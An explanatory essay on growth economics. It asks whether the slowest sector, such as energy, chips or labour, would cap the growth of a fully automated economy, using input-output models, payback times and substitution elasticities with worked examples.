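# Does the slowest sector set the pace of an automated economy? Robots, chips, energy and minerals growing together

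## What it means for the slowest sector to set the pace

Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask how fast an economy could grow if machines did all of its work, in factories and mines as well as in offices. Such an economy would still need steel, electricity, copper and computer chips, and some of the industries that supply them expand more slowly than others. A common view is that the slowest necessary industry would therefore hold back the rest. How true this is depends on what "slowest" means and on whether one input can replace another.

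### From a fixed workforce to compounding growth

Today a shortage of people limits what extra machinery can do. A building firm can buy a second excavator, but it then needs a second driver, and drivers can't be manufactured. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses this shortage to explain why modern economies invest so little in expansion. People consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories were built much faster, they would stand empty for lack of staff. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar point about the past in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025): machines have taken over many tasks, but people have always had to do the remaining ones, so adding machines eventually stops raising output.

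AI-controlled robots that could do nearly any physical job would remove that limit. They could dig the ore, run the steel mills, assemble more robots and build the power plants. The economy could then reinvest its output in more robots, factories and power plants, and each round of investment would increase the capacity available for the next. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), call this possibility an industrial explosion. In their account, a whole array of factories would reproduce itself, rather than any single robot. Some of those factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

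MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Suppose that automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and that their owners use three-quarters of them to build factories and the rest to make other goods. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling roughly every two and a half years. That rate lasts only as long as the factories can get everything they need, so a sector that supplies them too slowly would hold back their growth.

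An economy growing at a continuous rate of g per year doubles in 0.693/g years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), so a rate of 0.7 per year means doubling in about one year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year over the past 150 years, which means doubling about every 35 years. Binder thinks a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. He counts physical output rather than GDP because, once machines made everything, goods would become so cheap that dollar totals would be misleading.

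### What a robot needs

A robot with a steel frame also needs chips to control it and electricity to run. Economists call these inputs complements, because more steel is of little use to a robot maker who has run out of chips. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, as aluminium can replace some of the steel in the frame. A single product can involve both relations. The robot cannot run without electricity, but a gas plant or a solar farm can supply it, so a shortage of gas turbines need not cause a shortage of working robots.

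The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily the mix of inputs changes when relative prices change. Suppose chips double in price relative to steel. If σ = 0, robot makers still use as many chips per tonne of steel as before, because the design fixes the ratio. If σ = 0.5 they use about 29% fewer, and if σ = 2 they use 75% fewer. When σ is below 1, the saving in chips is too small to offset the higher price, so chips take up a larger share of the robot's cost, and the two inputs count as complements. The share of chips shrinks when σ is above 1. The value of σ also depends on how long robot makers have to respond. A factory with a finished design and a delivery due next week can hardly change its mix, but it can change it much more if it has two years to redesign the product.

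A second distinction is between reproducible inputs and fixed factors. Steel, chips and electricity are reproducible, because a society that wants more of them can build more mills, chip plants and power stations. Land and the ore in the ground are fixed factors, meaning that investment cannot change their supply or the rate at which it grows. Human labour is also a fixed factor over the span of years that matters here, because population does not rise to match the number of new factories. Much of the argument for an industrial explosion rests on the claim that robots and AI would turn labour into a reproducible input.

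Sergio Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* describes a class of models in which growth can continue without increasing returns to scale if producers can make a "core" of capital goods without using, directly or indirectly, any factor that nobody can accumulate, such as land. Avoiding indirect use is hard because even a robot, which contains no land, is made with steel whose ore came from a particular piece of ground. An economy confined to the Earth probably never meets the condition in the strict sense, so the practical question is how much growth the available ore, land and sunlight allow.

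### Four claims in one phrase

The statement that the slowest sector sets the pace can mean at least four things:

- Output cannot outgrow the input that has grown slowest so far.
- Output cannot outgrow the sector with the longest payback time, which is the time a sector's capital needs to produce the output of its own kind that goes, directly and through suppliers, into building that capital again.
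- Output cannot outgrow the longest lead time, the delay between committing resources to new capacity and that capacity producing.
- A factor that nobody can expand puts a cap on output.

These are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

Past growth rates are the easiest evidence to find, but they show how fast an industry can grow only if it was already expanding as fast as it could. Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought report that the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. If robots could never multiply faster than that, an economy in which they did all the work would struggle to double in less time. But Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots could double in about a year once cheap AI is available to control them. The six years largely reflect how many robots were worth buying when, as Binder describes, an industrial arm could neither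 see nor think and somebody had to program its every motion at great expense.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a more careful economic version of this claim in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Even if every task but one had infinite output, total output could be no larger than the output of the remaining task, which they call a weak link. This limits the level of output at a given moment, but it limits growth only if the scarce task also keeps growing slowly. That premise is reasonable in their model because the slow input is human labour. In the scenario where the model does produce explosive growth, it does so only when machines take over the last weak links. Applying the argument to power plants or mines therefore requires showing separately that those cannot speed up.

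Payback times give a limit that does not rest on history at all. Binder explains it in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* with a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules of energy to make from raw materials and delivers 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs only on such panels can grow at a rate of at most 0.1 per day, even if robots, steel and everything else cost no energy to make. This means a doubling in about seven days. (The doubling time comes out shorter than the payback time because each new panel starts contributing before the old ones have finished repaying themselves.)

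The same reasoning applies to steel mills, which need steel, and to machinery makers, which need machinery. The sector with the longest payback time sets the tightest limit on growth, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that sector is energy. The economy can't grow faster than this limit, but it can grow more slowly, because the slowest sector has to supply all the others while it reproduces itself. In Binder's solar-powered case, the electricity sector comes close to setting the pace, since it would permit a doubling in about 1.1 years on its own and the whole economy takes about 1.4.

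In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse put lead times for new power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, leaving permits aside. An economy that depends on three-year projects can still double in less than three years, because builders can start many plants at once and start more of them every month.

A small calculation shows what the delay does. Take a plant whose yearly output suffices to build one more plant like it. Without any delay the stock of plants would grow at a rate of 1 per year and double in about eight months. Now let every plant take two years to build, with all the materials committed on the first day. The plants that open today are the ones that a smaller economy could afford two years ago, smaller by a factor of e^(−2g), so the growth rate has to satisfy

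g = e^(−2g).

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.43 per year, or a doubling time of 1.6 years. The delay slows growth a great deal, but the economy still doubles in less time than it takes to finish a plant. However, if nobody has yet ordered any plants, the lead time means that no new output arrives for two years, however much investors are willing to pay.

Fixed factors limit how large an economy can become, but not how fast it gets there. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's work, the economist Timothy Taylor points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. How much this matters depends on how far the economy is from the limit. Suppose people must still do one task in twenty. Binder argues that production could then grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since those whom machines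 replace in the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. Twentyfold growth is a little more than four doublings. Sunlight leaves far more room, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human energy production equals roughly 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Oil leaves much less, and Binder expects the cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Growth would then stall only if nothing else could do what oil does.

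A fixed factor can also determine the growth rate itself. If the factor grows slowly on its own and nothing can replace it, the cap on output rises at the same slow rate. An economy that has reached the cap can grow no faster unless better technology reduces the amount of the factor needed per unit of output. Human labour is in roughly this position today.

### Who relies on these claims, and what depends on them

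Economists who study weak links mainly have in mind a scarce input that improves slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones trace this idea to William Baumol's 1967 work and write that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Some people who follow AI closely think of chips instead. One reader commented on Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that chipmaking is very complex, has long lead times and could plausibly become the bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder doubts it, because chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs and a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought also expect fast growth, but they acknowledge that one type of capital could hold it back if its costs fell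 more slowly than the rest.

Part of this disagreement is about the starting point. Jones has in mind a long period in which people still do some of the essential work, and he observes that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than those of the 1970s without making their users 100 million times more productive. Binder assumes full automation from the start. He says in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that the usual forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, which may be correct but is a claim about technology. The two positions are compatible on human labour, but they differ on whether steel, power or chips would become the weak link once human labour no longer was.

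Whether the slowest sector sets the pace determines how many years physical industry would lag behind AI. Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, expect the industrial explosion to start later than the rapid improvement of AI, because cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work. They also expect it to be slower at first. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, while millions of robots would take years to build. Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* that today's economy also makes too little machinery and raw metal to switch to fast growth at once. While industry lags, technologies that need large physical experiments would be delayed, as would the extra power plants and chip factories that could speed up AI further.

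The doubling time largely determines how soon an automated economy could raise living standards. Binder estimates that bringing the whole world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output grows tenfold in a little over three years if it doubles every year, but in about 33 years if it doubles every decade. The doubling time matters just as much for the balance of power between states. A two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's output if both double every year, but only about 15% more if both double every decade.

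## How growth works when every input is needed in fixed proportions

If every product needs its inputs in fixed ratios, the elasticity of substitution is zero. Economists name this assumption after Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The growth rate generally depends on several sectors at once even under this assumption, which is the most favourable one for the idea that the slowest sector sets the pace, because nobody can work around a shortage.

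### Materials, equipment and wear

Producers use up some inputs and reuse others. A car plant uses up steel with every car, but the press that shapes the steel lasts for years.

*Essays in Economics*, a collection of Leontief's papers, gives a small example of the inputs that producers use up. Growing a bushel of wheat takes 0.25 bushels of wheat and 0.14 yards of cloth. Making a yard of cloth takes 0.40 bushels of wheat and 0.12 yards of cloth. These four numbers form a matrix, A, with a column for each industry and a row for each input. If farms grow 100 bushels and mills make 50 yards, together they use up 45 bushels and 20 yards, which leaves 55 bushels and 30 yards for households.

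If x is the list of total outputs, then Ax is the list of materials that production uses up, and x − Ax is what remains. Multiplying what remains by the inverse matrix (I − A)⁻¹, where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged, gives the total output needed to produce it. By this calculation, farms have to grow about 1.46 bushels of wheat for every extra bushel that reaches a household. That total includes the bushel itself, the wheat used to grow it, the wheat used to make the cloth that went into growing it, and so on along the chain.

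The chain adds up to a finite amount only if production uses up less than it makes. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the exact condition, known as the Hawkins–Simon theorem, which requires the largest eigenvalue of A to be below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a list of numbers whose proportions it leaves unchanged. For wheat and cloth, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.43, so the condition holds.

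Leontief (1954), in *Mathematics in Economics*, described how to add the equipment. A second matrix, B, records how much of each product an industry must own per unit of its yearly output. Time enters the model only through B. A press that shapes 1,200 cars a year shapes only 100 a month, so its entry in B is twelve times larger if output is measured monthly, while the steel needed per car stays the same. Leontief reports that describing the US economy as 100 industries took 20 economists more than a year, and that a Harvard computer had produced the first solution of the growth equations, with 20 industries, a few weeks before his lecture.

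Equipment also wears out and has to be replaced. In *Essays in Economics*, Leontief includes replacements in A, along with materials. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts them in a separate matrix because some equipment wears out faster than others, as vehicles do compared with buildings. The result is the same either way, as long as replacements are counted.

If the owners reinvest everything, output has only two uses: it replaces what production has used up, or it becomes new equipment. The economy's present equipment is Bx, and an economy that grows at rate g has to add g times that amount each year. So

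x = Ax + gBx.

### An economy of machines and energy

A simple example is an economy with only two products, machines and energy. A machine factory needs 0.5 machines for each machine it makes per year, so each machine in the factory makes two new ones a year. Energy producers need 4 machines for each unit of energy they supply per year. Making a machine uses 0.1 units of energy, and for now we assume nothing wears out.

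To raise output by one machine a year, the owners have to put 0.5 machines into the machine factories. They also have to put 0.4 machines into power plants, which supply the extra 0.1 units of energy. The total of 0.9 is what *Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory* (2017) calls the full incremental capital intensity, meaning the equipment that extra output requires in the industry itself and among all its suppliers. Since every new machine becomes equipment, the growth rate satisfies

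1/g = 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9,

which gives g = 1.11. The economy doubles in 0.62 years, or about seven and a half months.

Each sector also limits how fast the economy can grow. A machine factory can reproduce its own equipment in half a year, so an economy that depends on it can grow no faster than 1/0.5 = 2 per year. Producing one unit of energy per year requires 4 machines, which took 0.4 units of energy to make. They produce that much energy in 0.4 years, so the energy sector's limit is 1/0.4 = 2.5 per year. The economy's actual rate of 1.11 per year is well below both limits.

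The reason is that the two sectors share one stock of machines. Suppose a fraction k of the machines is in machine factories and the rest is in power plants. For every machine in the economy, the factories have the capacity to make 2k new ones a year, and the power plants supply enough energy to make 2.5(1 − k). Actual output is the smaller of the two. With an even split, the economy grows at 1.0 and some energy is wasted. With 70% of the machines in factories, it grows at only 0.75 because the factories run short of energy. The best split puts 56% in factories, where both expressions equal 1.11. Either sector could reach its own limit only if it had all the machines.

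The table shows what happens when energy becomes hungrier for equipment.

| Machines needed per unit of yearly energy output | Energy's own limit (per year) | Growth rate of the economy (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Share of new machines that go to energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 44% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 62% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 3.1 | 89% |

When energy needs 40 machines per unit, the economy grows at 89% of the rate that energy alone would permit, so energy nearly sets the pace. When it needs 8, energy already has the tighter limit, but the economy grows at only about 60% of that limit.

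Halving the equipment that machine factories need also speeds up growth, but the gain depends on how much equipment power plants need. If power plants need 4 machines per unit of output, the growth rate rises by 38%, even though machine factories already use far less equipment per unit of output than power plants do. If power plants need 40, the growth rate rises by only 6%, whereas halving the power plants' own requirement would raise it by 80%.

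If a tenth of all machines wears out each year, the growth rate falls by 0.1 in every row of the table. That is about a tenth of the growth rate for an economy growing at 1.11, but nearly half for one growing at 0.22. If people consumed half of the new machines, the growth rate before subtracting wear would fall by half.

### One rate and one mix

With hundreds of sectors nobody can find the growth rate by trying out splits. The balance equation does the same job once it is rearranged as

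Mx = (1/g)x, where M = (I − A)⁻¹B.

This means that 1/g is an eigenvalue of M, and that multiplying x, the mix of sectors, by M leaves its proportions unchanged. A matrix with 400 sectors can have up to 400 eigenvalues. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, if no entry of M is negative and every sector depends on every other, either directly or through suppliers, only the largest eigenvalue comes with a mix in which all outputs are positive. The others would require some sector to produce a negative amount, so the economy has only one possible growth rate, the lowest of those the eigenvalues give. Leontief applies the theorem to this matrix in a 1970 paper reprinted in *Essays in Economics*, and Binder applies it to find the maximum growth rate of an automated US economy.

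Prices give a more intuitive reason why all sectors can grow together at only one rate. In the example where energy needs 4 machines, suppose a unit of energy costs as much as 4.44 machines. An energy producer then owns 4 machines for every 4.44 machines' worth of energy it sells in a year, a return of 111%. A machine factory owns 0.5 machines for each machine it makes per year. It pays 0.44 of a machine for energy and keeps 0.56, which is also a return of 111%. At these prices, equipment earns 111% a year in both sectors. If the owners reinvest all of it, the total value of equipment grows by 111% a year, so if all sectors grow at the same rate, that rate must be 111%. Such prices exist for any number of sectors that all depend on each other.

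This link between returns and growth is one of the main results of John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945, first published in German in 1938). The paper describes an economy as a list of processes, each of which turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others in one period. A machine is both an input and an output of a process, and it comes out as a different, older good. Two goods can each be used to make the other. Workers consume only the necessities of life, and the owners reinvest everything else. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has exactly one equilibrium expansion factor, the number by which all its activities multiply each period. This factor equals 1 plus the interest rate, and it is the largest that the available processes allow.

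His proof also shows precisely how the slowest good matters. For any mix of processes, the good with the lowest ratio of amount produced to amount used limits how fast that mix can expand. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) identifies production bottlenecks in this way, as the goods with the smallest feasible growth factor. But the owners can change the mix. The maximum growth factor is the highest value that the lowest ratio can reach over all possible mixes. At the best mix, every good with a positive price has the same ratio, so no scarce good is slower than any other. Any good that the economy produces in excess is free.

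Whether the economy has a single growth rate depends on how its sectors are connected. Von Neumann assumes that every process uses or produces at least a trace of every good, since the economy could otherwise break up into disconnected parts. Racehorses, for example, come only from other racehorses and breed slowly, but no steel mill needs one, so their slow breeding does not slow the growth of steel output. A slow sector can hold back only those sectors that need its product, directly or through their suppliers.

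### How payback times limit growth

Entry Mᵢⱼ of M is the total output of sector i needed, directly and through suppliers, to build the equipment that produces one unit of sector j's output per year. The diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ, the amount of its own product that sector i needs, is the sector's payback time.

The limit that a payback time places on growth follows in two lines. Written out for sector i, the equation Mx = (1/g)x reads

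xᵢ/g = Mᵢ₁x₁ + … + Mᵢᵢxᵢ + … + Mᵢₙxₙ.

No term on the right is negative, so the left side is at least as large as Mᵢᵢxᵢ alone. Dividing by xᵢ gives 1/g ≥ Mᵢᵢ, and therefore

g ≤ 1/Mᵢᵢ.

This holds for every sector, so the longest payback time gives the tightest of these limits.

The economy usually grows more slowly than sector i's limit because the sector also supplies output for the expansion of other sectors, and the inequality leaves those terms out. Multiplying the first equation by g and dividing by xᵢ shows that g × Mᵢᵢ is the share of sector i's output that goes into its own expansion. This share is also the ratio of the economy's growth rate to the sector's limit, so the economy grows at close to that limit when most of the sector's output goes into its own expansion. In the two-sector economy, the share for energy is 44% when energy needs 4 machines per unit and 89% when it needs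 40. In Binder's solar-powered economy, the share for electricity is roughly three-quarters.

When many sectors matter, the economy can grow far more slowly than any single limit suggests. If all equipment consists of one kind of machine, as in the example, 1/g is the sum of the payback times (0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9). With ten such sectors, each with a payback time of half a year, 1/g = 5 and the economy doubles in about three and a half years, although any one sector alone would allow a doubling in about four months. Since all ten have the same payback time, the slow growth can't be attributed to a slowest sector.

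Payback times can miss the constraint entirely. Suppose that lathe makers use only presses as equipment, press makers use only lathes, and each needs one unit of equipment per unit of yearly output. Neither industry uses its own product as equipment, so both payback times are zero and place no limit on growth. Yet the economy cannot grow faster than 1 per year, because each industry needs the other's output to expand. For any two sectors, g is at most 1/√(Mᵢⱼ × Mⱼᵢ), which gives the limit of 1 here. Short payback times are therefore weak evidence that fast growth is possible, although a long one is good evidence that it is impossible.

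### Why a capital-hungry sector need not fall behind

In the model, an industry that needs a lot of equipment grows at the same rate as the others but takes a larger share of the new equipment. If the energy sector needs 8 machines per unit instead of 4, its share of new machines rises from 44% to 62%, and the growth rate of both sectors falls from 1.11 to 0.77. The whole economy slows because machines that go into power plants cannot make more machines.

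Prices give the owners a reason to invest in this way. If energy were scarce, its price would rise above the level at which both sectors earn the same return, and building power plants would be the better investment until the shortage ended. Von Neumann finds that, under his assumptions, the normal price mechanism leads to the technically most efficient mix of processes.

A forecaster who projects each sector separately and then takes the lowest figure is doing something quite different. Suppose energy supply has grown by 3% a year in recent decades and machine output by 10%. The forecast for an economy that needs both would be 3%. Neither of those figures appears in the model, where the growth rate depends only on A and B. The forecast would be right only if energy were a fixed factor whose supply grew at 3% a year whatever its producers invested. If an automated economy started out short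 of energy, its energy sector would even have to grow faster than the rest for a while, until the mix was right. (The turnpike theorem concerns paths of this kind, from a given starting mix to a later goal.)

Another shortcut is to use the lowest payback limit as the growth rate, but this errs in the opposite direction. In the economy where energy needs 4 machines per unit, it gives a growth rate of 2, almost twice the true rate.

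### What the model takes for granted

Von Neumann assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output. Mining is an exception, since miners tend to dig the best ore first. If worsening sites raised the equipment needed per unit of energy from 4 machines to 8, the growth rate would fall from 1.11 to 0.77 as the economy expanded. Better technology would raise it. Each such change requires recalculating the rate, so any rate from the model applies only to one level of technology and one quality of resources.

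He also assumes that natural factors of production, including labour, can expand without limit. The growth rate he derives therefore applies only until the economy reaches the limit of some fixed factor.

The model also assumes that owners can direct new investment to any sector at once. As long as all sectors are growing, this doesn't require moving machines that are already in place. The assumption becomes a problem when the economy starts with the wrong mix of industries. In the version in *Essays in Economics*, a shrinking industry releases its equipment immediately for use elsewhere, and every sector always runs at full capacity. *Input output system involving nontransferable goods* (1968) points out that installed equipment can hardly move between factories. The paper shows that the standard equations agree with a more realistic model only if capital is "perfectly malleable", a condition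 it calls very unrealistic. A maximum growth rate is therefore a poor guide to the first years after automation, when the economy would still have today's mix of industries.

Ten Raa notes that the dynamic input-output model also implicitly treats production as instantaneous, an assumption he dropped in his own work in 1986. Adding lead times lowers the growth rate but keeps the general form of the basic equation.

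Von Neumann's model assumes fixed proportions less rigidly than Leontief's does. Each of von Neumann's processes has a fixed recipe, but there may be more processes than goods, so an economy can have several recipes for the same product and use whichever is most profitable. Leontief's tables give each industry one recipe at a time, though the recipes change over the years. In the 1970 paper, he compared the US tables for 1947 and 1958 and found that supplying food and drugs had come to require more chemicals, while supplying vehicles and appliances required less metal. He did not expect such equations to produce general laws of growth, and in *Essays in Economics* he describes the results as "primarily a storehouse of systematically organized factual information". A growth rate calculated from one year's table shows how fast an economy could expand if producers kept using that year's recipes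 even after some inputs became expensive.

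## How growth changes when inputs can replace one another

When an input becomes scarce, its price rises and producers look for ways to use less of it. Models with fixed proportions rule this out. Economists usually allow for it with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which they can use to calculate how much a slow-growing input holds back the others at any elasticity of substitution, σ. The result is very sensitive to σ, but it depends even more on whether the economy can make more of the slow-growing input.

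### Inputs that grow at different rates

With two inputs, in quantities X₁ and X₂, output is

Y = (a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights a₁ and a₂ reflect how important each input is. The exponent r is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. As σ falls towards 0, the formula approaches fixed proportions, where the scarcer input alone determines output. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes a product of powers of the two inputs, known as the Cobb–Douglas function.

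If firms pay each input what one more unit of it adds to output, the cost share of input 1 is s₁ = a₁(X₁/Y)^r. Two results follow. Output grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their cost shares:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂.

And the ratio of the two cost shares, s₁/s₂, changes at the rate r(g₁ − g₂).

By the first equation, an input that makes up 5% of costs has only a small effect on growth today, however slowly it grows and whatever the value of σ. The second equation determines what happens later. Suppose input 1 is the slower one, so that g₁ − g₂ is negative. If σ is below 1, r is also negative, so the product of the two is positive. The slow input's share of costs then rises until it makes up nearly all of them, and output growth falls towards g₁. If σ = 1, the cost shares never change, and output keeps growing at the same weighted average of g₁ and g₂. If σ is above 1,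 the slow input's share shrinks towards zero, and output growth rises towards g₂.

The last section mentioned a forecaster who expects energy supply to grow by 3% a year and machines by 10%. Suppose investment cannot change those rates and energy starts at 5% of costs. Output then initially grows at 9.65% a year, whatever the value of σ.

| σ | Energy's cost share after 25 years | After 50 years | Output growth after 25 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
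|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | nearly 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 64% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 9.65% | 9.65% | 9.65% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 10% |

The forecast of 3% is therefore right in the long run for any σ below 1, but at σ = 0.5 it is still badly wrong after 50 years. Growth falls toward 3% sooner when the inputs' growth rates are further apart, so an energy shortage would quickly slow an automated economy that expanded everything else. If machines grew at 73% a year instead of 10%, energy would reach 64% of costs after five years instead of fifty, and output growth would by then have dropped from about 70% to 29%.

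Computers have grown much faster than other inputs, yet Jones and Tonetti report that their share of US business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A σ below 1 would produce such a fall, because prices would drop faster than quantities rose. But the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper, so this series is only weak evidence about the size of σ.

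### The ceiling that a fixed input sets

Now let one input stay at its present level for good while all the others grow without limit. When σ is below 1, the exponent r is negative, so the terms for the growing inputs shrink to zero. Only the fixed input's term remains. If that input had a cost share of s at the start, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)).

For an input with a 5% share, this is 20^(σ/(1−σ)). The table compares it with two cases that Jones and Tonetti work out. In one, software, which is about 2% of GDP, becomes unlimited. In the other, machines with infinite productivity do half of all paid work, which is about a third of GDP.

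| σ | Unlimited software | A third of the economy unlimited | Everything unlimited except 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.25 | 1.007× | 1.14× | 2.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.02× | 1.5× | 20× |
| 0.75 | 1.06× | 3.4× | 8,000× |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Unlimited software raises output very little unless σ is close to 1. Unlimited cognitive work raises it more, but only by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti now use. On his blog, Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor cites a similar figure from an article by Jones, in which GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced half of all inputs. That figure corresponds to σ = 0.2.

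The last column matters most for an automated economy, and it is the most sensitive to σ. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the ceiling about 3,000-fold. The formula assumes that σ stays the same even after output has grown a thousandfold, but economists mostly estimate σ for capital and labour, from data in which the quantities changed much less. The figure of 8,000 is therefore not a forecast. The column does show that a fixed input with a small cost share can stop growth almost at once or hardly matter for a dozen doublings of output, and that the cost share alone doesn't determine which will happen.

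Growth slows gradually as output approaches its ceiling. At σ = 0.5, the first doubling of the other inputs raises output by 90%, almost as if nothing were fixed. By the time the other inputs have grown 19-fold, output has grown tenfold and the fixed input accounts for half of all costs. Doubling the other inputs again raises output by only a third.

### When the economy can make more of the slow input

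Both tables are based on the assumption that the price of the slow input has no effect on its supply, which is reasonable for land but not for electricity. Under this assumption, nobody would build another power plant even if energy came to absorb 90% of all spending.

In a hypothetical automated economy that reinvests everything and doubles every year, power plants make up 5% of the value of equipment and machines make up the rest. Power plants then become ten times as expensive per unit of energy, perhaps because the good sites have run out. With fixed proportions, the equipment needed per unit of output costs 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as much as before. Each year's output therefore adds less new capacity, and the doubling time rises to 1.45 years. Power plants' share of new investment rises from 5% to about a third. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, producers use less energy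 per unit of output, so the cost of equipment rises by only 23% and the doubling time is 1.23 years.

If the energy supply were fixed instead, the economy with σ = 0 would not grow at all, and the one with σ = 0.5 would never exceed twenty times its starting size. A tenfold rise in the cost of energy lengthens the doubling time by less than half, even when σ = 0, whereas a fixed supply eventually ends growth for any σ below 1. The two cases can look alike at first because energy becomes more expensive in both, but when supply is fixed, the higher price brings no new supply.

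If the slow input is fixed, σ determines whether there is a ceiling and how high it is. If the economy can make more of that input, σ determines only how much its cost slows growth.

### One task in twenty

Workers can change jobs in Binder's argument about one task in twenty, so he expects output to rise twentyfold before they run short. This only seems to contradict the first row of the ceiling table, where output cannot rise at all because proportions are fixed and one input is stuck at its present level.

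Suppose 100 people do twenty tasks, with five people on each, and every product needs all twenty tasks in equal amounts. Robots then take over nineteen of the tasks and can do as much of them as needed. If the 95 people they replace stop working, output stays the same, because five people still do the last task. If those 95 people join the last task instead, twenty times as much of it gets done, and the robots can match that increase in the other nineteen. Output then rises twentyfold even though no task can substitute for another (σ = 0).

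A formula in the appendix to Jones and Tonetti leads to the same result. Suppose people are equally good at every task, and machines take over all but one task in twenty and can do unlimited amounts of the tasks they take over. Output is then multiplied by 20^(1/(1−σ)), which equals 20 × 20^(σ/(1−σ)). The first factor is the gain from moving the workers into the remaining tasks, and the second is the ceiling from the table. The product is 20 at σ = 0, about 54 at σ = 0.25 and 400 at σ = 0.5.

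The twentyfold gain requires that the remaining task employ only a twentieth of today's workers. That is different from a twentieth of all tasks, because Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of the tasks in US private business by 2023, leaving 19% to people. If people kept 5% of all tasks, each of those tasks would get 19/5 = 3.8 times as many workers as now, so at σ = 0 output could rise almost fourfold, which is only about two doublings.

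The workers also have to be able to do the job. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class among the tasks that might resist automation for decades. A displaced lorry driver could learn to do either, but not in a month, and an economy that doubled every year would need twice as many electricians every year. If the last task left to people required a rare talent, moving workers into it would achieve little.

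The argument extends to materials with several uses. If producers replaced copper in most of its uses, the copper they saved would be available for the few where nothing else works. An input with only one use has no other uses from which supply could be freed.

### What Jones and Tonetti project

Once all the workers have moved, growth depends on how fast people get better at the remaining tasks. Economists have studied whether and when that happens using models in which tasks are complements and machines gradually take them over. The first, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion and his co-authors, assumes that automation spreads at a rate set outside the model and that machines never improve at the tasks they already do. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may then hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research. In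 2024, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu added machines that improve at tasks they already do. In their model, automation raises capital's share of income and better machines lower it (because σ is below 1). These effects can balance, so that growth stays steady while machines take over one task after another.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, different tasks are complements, with σ = 0.3. Within a task, a machine can replace a worker entirely, and firms make the switch as soon as the machine is cheaper. New technology enters as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, capital and labour as a whole replace each other more easily than different tasks do.

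Jones and Tonetti first applied this to the past. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each sector's tasks and estimate which ones machines did in each decade. In private business, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and have since taken over roughly 1.7% of the remaining ones each year. Machines' productivity rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. The US would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 (the output growth that more labour and capital do not account for), because improving machines on the same tasks adds little when the other tasks hardly improve.

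The weak point in Jones and Tonetti's results is ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation spread, as they warned in the January version of their paper. If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

For the future they add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and this raises output again. They ran the model at two speeds:

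- **As in private business so far.** Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be at constant growth.
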